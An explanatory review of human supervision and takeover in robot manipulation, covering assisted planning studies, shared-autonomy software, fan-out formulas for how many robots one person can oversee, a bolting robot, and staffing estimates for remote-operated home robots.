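A person can also leave the planning to the robot but approve every movement. In *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020), Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah tested this with a two-armed robot and 12 experts. Six had a background in bomb disposal, and six had operated a robot for MIT in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest. The experts used the robot to move a cylinder into a container, pull another out of a box while holding the box still, and open a cabinet to press a button inside.

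The experts did each task in four ways. In two of them, they moved a small replica of the robot's arms and the robot copied the movement, with either camera images alone or an added 3D view. In the third, they used a screen to set a target position for the robot's hands, and the robot planned how to get there. In the fourth, assisted planning, the robot suggested each next movement as an animation, and the experts could either approve it or reject it and set the target themselves.

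Assisted planning was significantly faster than setting every target by hand, and its times didn't differ significantly from those with the replica. On two of the three tasks, its estimated time fell between those of the two replica set-ups. Assisted planning also resulted in fewer collisions than any other method, and the experts reported a lower workload. The p-values for the collision results differ between the main text and the supplement, but both sets are significant.

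The suggestions helped most when operators lacked the relevant background. When people had to set the targets themselves, the bomb-disposal group took longer than the contest group. The estimated difference was 1.72, which is probably a ratio because the model used a logarithmic scale. With suggestions, the groups' times did not differ significantly, but six people per group are too few to show that the groups were equally fast.

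Autonomy more than halved the time in the sorting task but saved these experts no time compared with the replica. One likely reason is that they were much better at manual control. They trained for as long as they needed on a device shaped like the robot's arms, while the people sorting objects had at most 10 minutes of practice per method. Approving each movement also takes time.

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues did not measure how often operators rejected a suggestion, which is a kind of override that comes before the movement starts. Their study therefore shows that the arrangement works, but not how the experts and the robot divided the work. It also has no failure rate to compare, because each person had to complete two successful trials of every task.

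### When the robot takes over from the person

Software can also take over from the person. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each used two handles to steer two robot arms and move blocks and test tubes. Ten worked without help. For another ten, the software stepped in according to the geometry of the task. For the last ten, it stepped in when it had classified them as frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second, based on their face, pulse and arm movements. The software then took over one arm, whose handle moved by itself, while the person kept control of the other.

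| | No help | Help triggered by geometry | Help triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Mental workload, easiest task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Average completion, test-tube rack | 53% | 57% | 40% |

People felt more in control when the software sometimes took control away from them. They also reported a higher workload on the easiest task, and those with emotion-triggered help completed the least of the test-tube task (40%). Liang and colleagues conclude that this kind of help preserved people's sense of control without harming performance, but the low completion figure is hard to reconcile with the claim about performance. The groups contained different people and the comparisons are only descriptive, so none of these differences is well established.

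Some people focused so hard on the camera image that they missed the messages saying the software was going to help, and they had small struggles with it for control of the arm. When a robot takes over from a person, the person may therefore resist because they missed a message, a problem that a supervisor taking over from a robot arm doesn't have.

The software can also take over needlessly. It chose among seven states when estimating how people felt, and its estimates matched their own accounts only 26% of the time. People in the emotion-triggered group reported one of the four negative states in just 11% of their annotations, so some of them may have lost control of an arm while they were concentrating happily.

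### How many robots can one person supervise?

Overrides also limit how many robots one person can supervise. If an arm needs six takeovers an hour and each lasts 2 minutes, it takes up 12 minutes of every hour, or 20% of a supervisor's time. Five such arms would fill her time, while three would leave some slack for takeovers that coincide.

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the interaction time, which the person spends on a robot, and the neglect time, for which the robot can work acceptably without her:

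fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

In the example, each arm works for 8 minutes between 2-minute takeovers, so the fan-out is (2 + 8) / 2 = 5.

The formula assumes that the robots never need her at the same time. The next table drops that assumption and lets the working times and takeovers vary at random around the same averages. In the middle column, the arms stop and request help, then wait their turn. In the last column, they don't stop, and the supervisor misses any failure that arises while she is steering another arm:

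| Arms | Average wait after a request | Failures missed while she is busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 0% |
| 3 | 0.9 minutes | 33% |
| 4 | 1.6 minutes | 43% |
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 50% |

A supervisor can manage three arms if they ask for help, because each arm waits less than a minute per request. If she has to override them instead, she misses a third of the failures, even if she notices every failure that occurs while her hands are free. A fan-out that works for requests can therefore be far too high when the supervisor has to override.

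Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and any delay before the person notices that an arm needs her. If each arm waits 1 minute in the queue and 1 minute to be noticed, the fan-out falls from 5 to 8 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.

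In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one person supervised four military drones. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because of delays in noticing. Even in a highly automated version, where operators stepped in only by exception, it fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. By the simple calculation, three arms would keep the supervisor busy 60% of the time, and four arms 80%.

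### Distrust lowers the number

Neglect time depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich note that people who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner. If a distrustful supervisor takes over after 4 minutes instead of 8, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3, even though the arm is no worse. Needless overrides therefore take up her time at the joystick and leave less of it for other robots.

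Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tried to measure neglect time by leaving simulated search robots alone until they got stuck. The times they measured were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videos showed that people redirected robots before they reached a dead end and gave them short, safe goals because they doubted the robots could sort out small problems.

Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long each robot stayed active between commands. They note that an active robot isn't necessarily neglected, because the person may be watching to make sure it stops in the right place. A supervisor who has to watch every movement of an arm has no neglect time, so her fan-out is 1 even if she never touches the controls. This fits the result from Hoque and colleagues, whose participants got more done with three arms when the arms signaled that they needed help.

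Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and people fall further below that limit the more they misjudge the robot's ability.

Most of this research uses vehicles and search robots. An arm can do damage while unattended, so the time it can safely be left alone may be shorter than the time it appears to work well.

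### A robot that tightens bolts

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* describes one division of work. The robot tightens the bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes. It approaches the bolt, locates it, fits a tool over it, tightens it, turns back slightly to free the tool and withdraws. After each of these six steps, the operator checks the result and decides whether the robot should continue or repeat the step. She can also take over at any time, but she can't make small corrections while the robot is moving itself, because only one of them can be in control at a time.

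The researchers tested three faults:

| Fault | Who deals with it | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misaligned with the bolt | The robot, by yielding on contact | 20, plus 20 with a rigid controller | No safety stops when yielding, 20 when rigid |
| Bolt 4.3 cm from where the robot expects it | The operator, who stops the arm and fits the tool | Number not given | The operator fitted the tool |
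| Broken bolt driver | The operator, who turns the bolt by moving the arm | 20 | 19 successes |

After a driver breaks, the operator's job is laborious. The arm's joints can't turn far enough to tighten the bolt in one go, so she has to turn the bolt part of the way, free the tool, refit it and turn again. Software stops the arm if it presses too hard, but the operator has to keep the arm from hitting itself.

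The researchers introduced all three faults deliberately, and they gave the robot the bolt's position because they hadn't built the vision system. The trials therefore show that a person can rescue the task, but not how often someone would have to. The researchers say no failure rate is available for the facility they have in mind.

That rate matters because rescues are slow. In a study at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, operators did similar bolting entirely by remote control. They took a median of 163–240 seconds per bolt, depending on experience, and spent about 30% of the working time on problems, mostly small misalignments. Autonomous systems take about 5 seconds per operation. If a rescue takes 200 seconds and one bolt in 100 needs one, the robot works for 500 seconds between rescues and the fan-out is 3.5. If one bolt in 10 needs a rescue, the fan-out is 1.25.

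The researchers suggest that one operator could supervise several of these robots, because a bolt that goes to plan takes none of her time. This contradicts their design, in which she approves every step. Even if each approval took only 2 seconds, the six approvals per bolt would take 12 seconds, more than twice the 5 seconds of autonomous work. To supervise several robots, she would have to approve each bolt once instead of approving every step, or check only the doubtful bolts.

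### Who starts a takeover in a working service?

In a commercial service, the customer may also decide when a person takes control. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told buyers they could schedule a staff member to guide the robot through chores it didn't know. A booked session isn't an override, and it is weak evidence about trust in the robot's autonomous work, because the customer already knows the robot can't do the chore alone.

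Warehouse picking is well suited to having the robot request help. An arm that can't find a good grip can stop and send an image to a remote worker, who marks where to hold the item. If an arm needs this six times an hour and each answer takes 10 seconds, it uses 1 minute of the worker's time per hour, so the fan-out (the number of arms one worker can support) is 60. If each request instead took 2 minutes of steering, the fan-out would be 5.

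Overrides need far more staff than booked sessions because somebody has to be watching while the robots work. In an invented service, 1,000 home robots each work 10 hours a week. If every customer books one 30-minute session a week, the sessions take 500 hours, or the full working week of 12 or 13 people. If each person watched one robot at a time, watching all the robots would take 10,000 hours, or 250 people. Even if each person could watch three at once, the service would need more than 80 people.

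These figures assume that the work is spread evenly over the week. If customers all want help on Saturday morning, the figures would be higher, though the company can offer them another time. It can also let a robot that has asked for help wait a few minutes. But it can't postpone an override, so it would need enough people on duty for the busiest hour.

We can't calculate an override rate from a service's total hours of remote control, because those hours also include booked sessions and requests for help. We would need the number of takeovers that supervisors started and the number of autonomous attempts they were watching. In a home, this supervision would require a stranger to look through the robot's cameras whenever it works. Many customers would probably refuse, and their robots would then have to operate without overrides.
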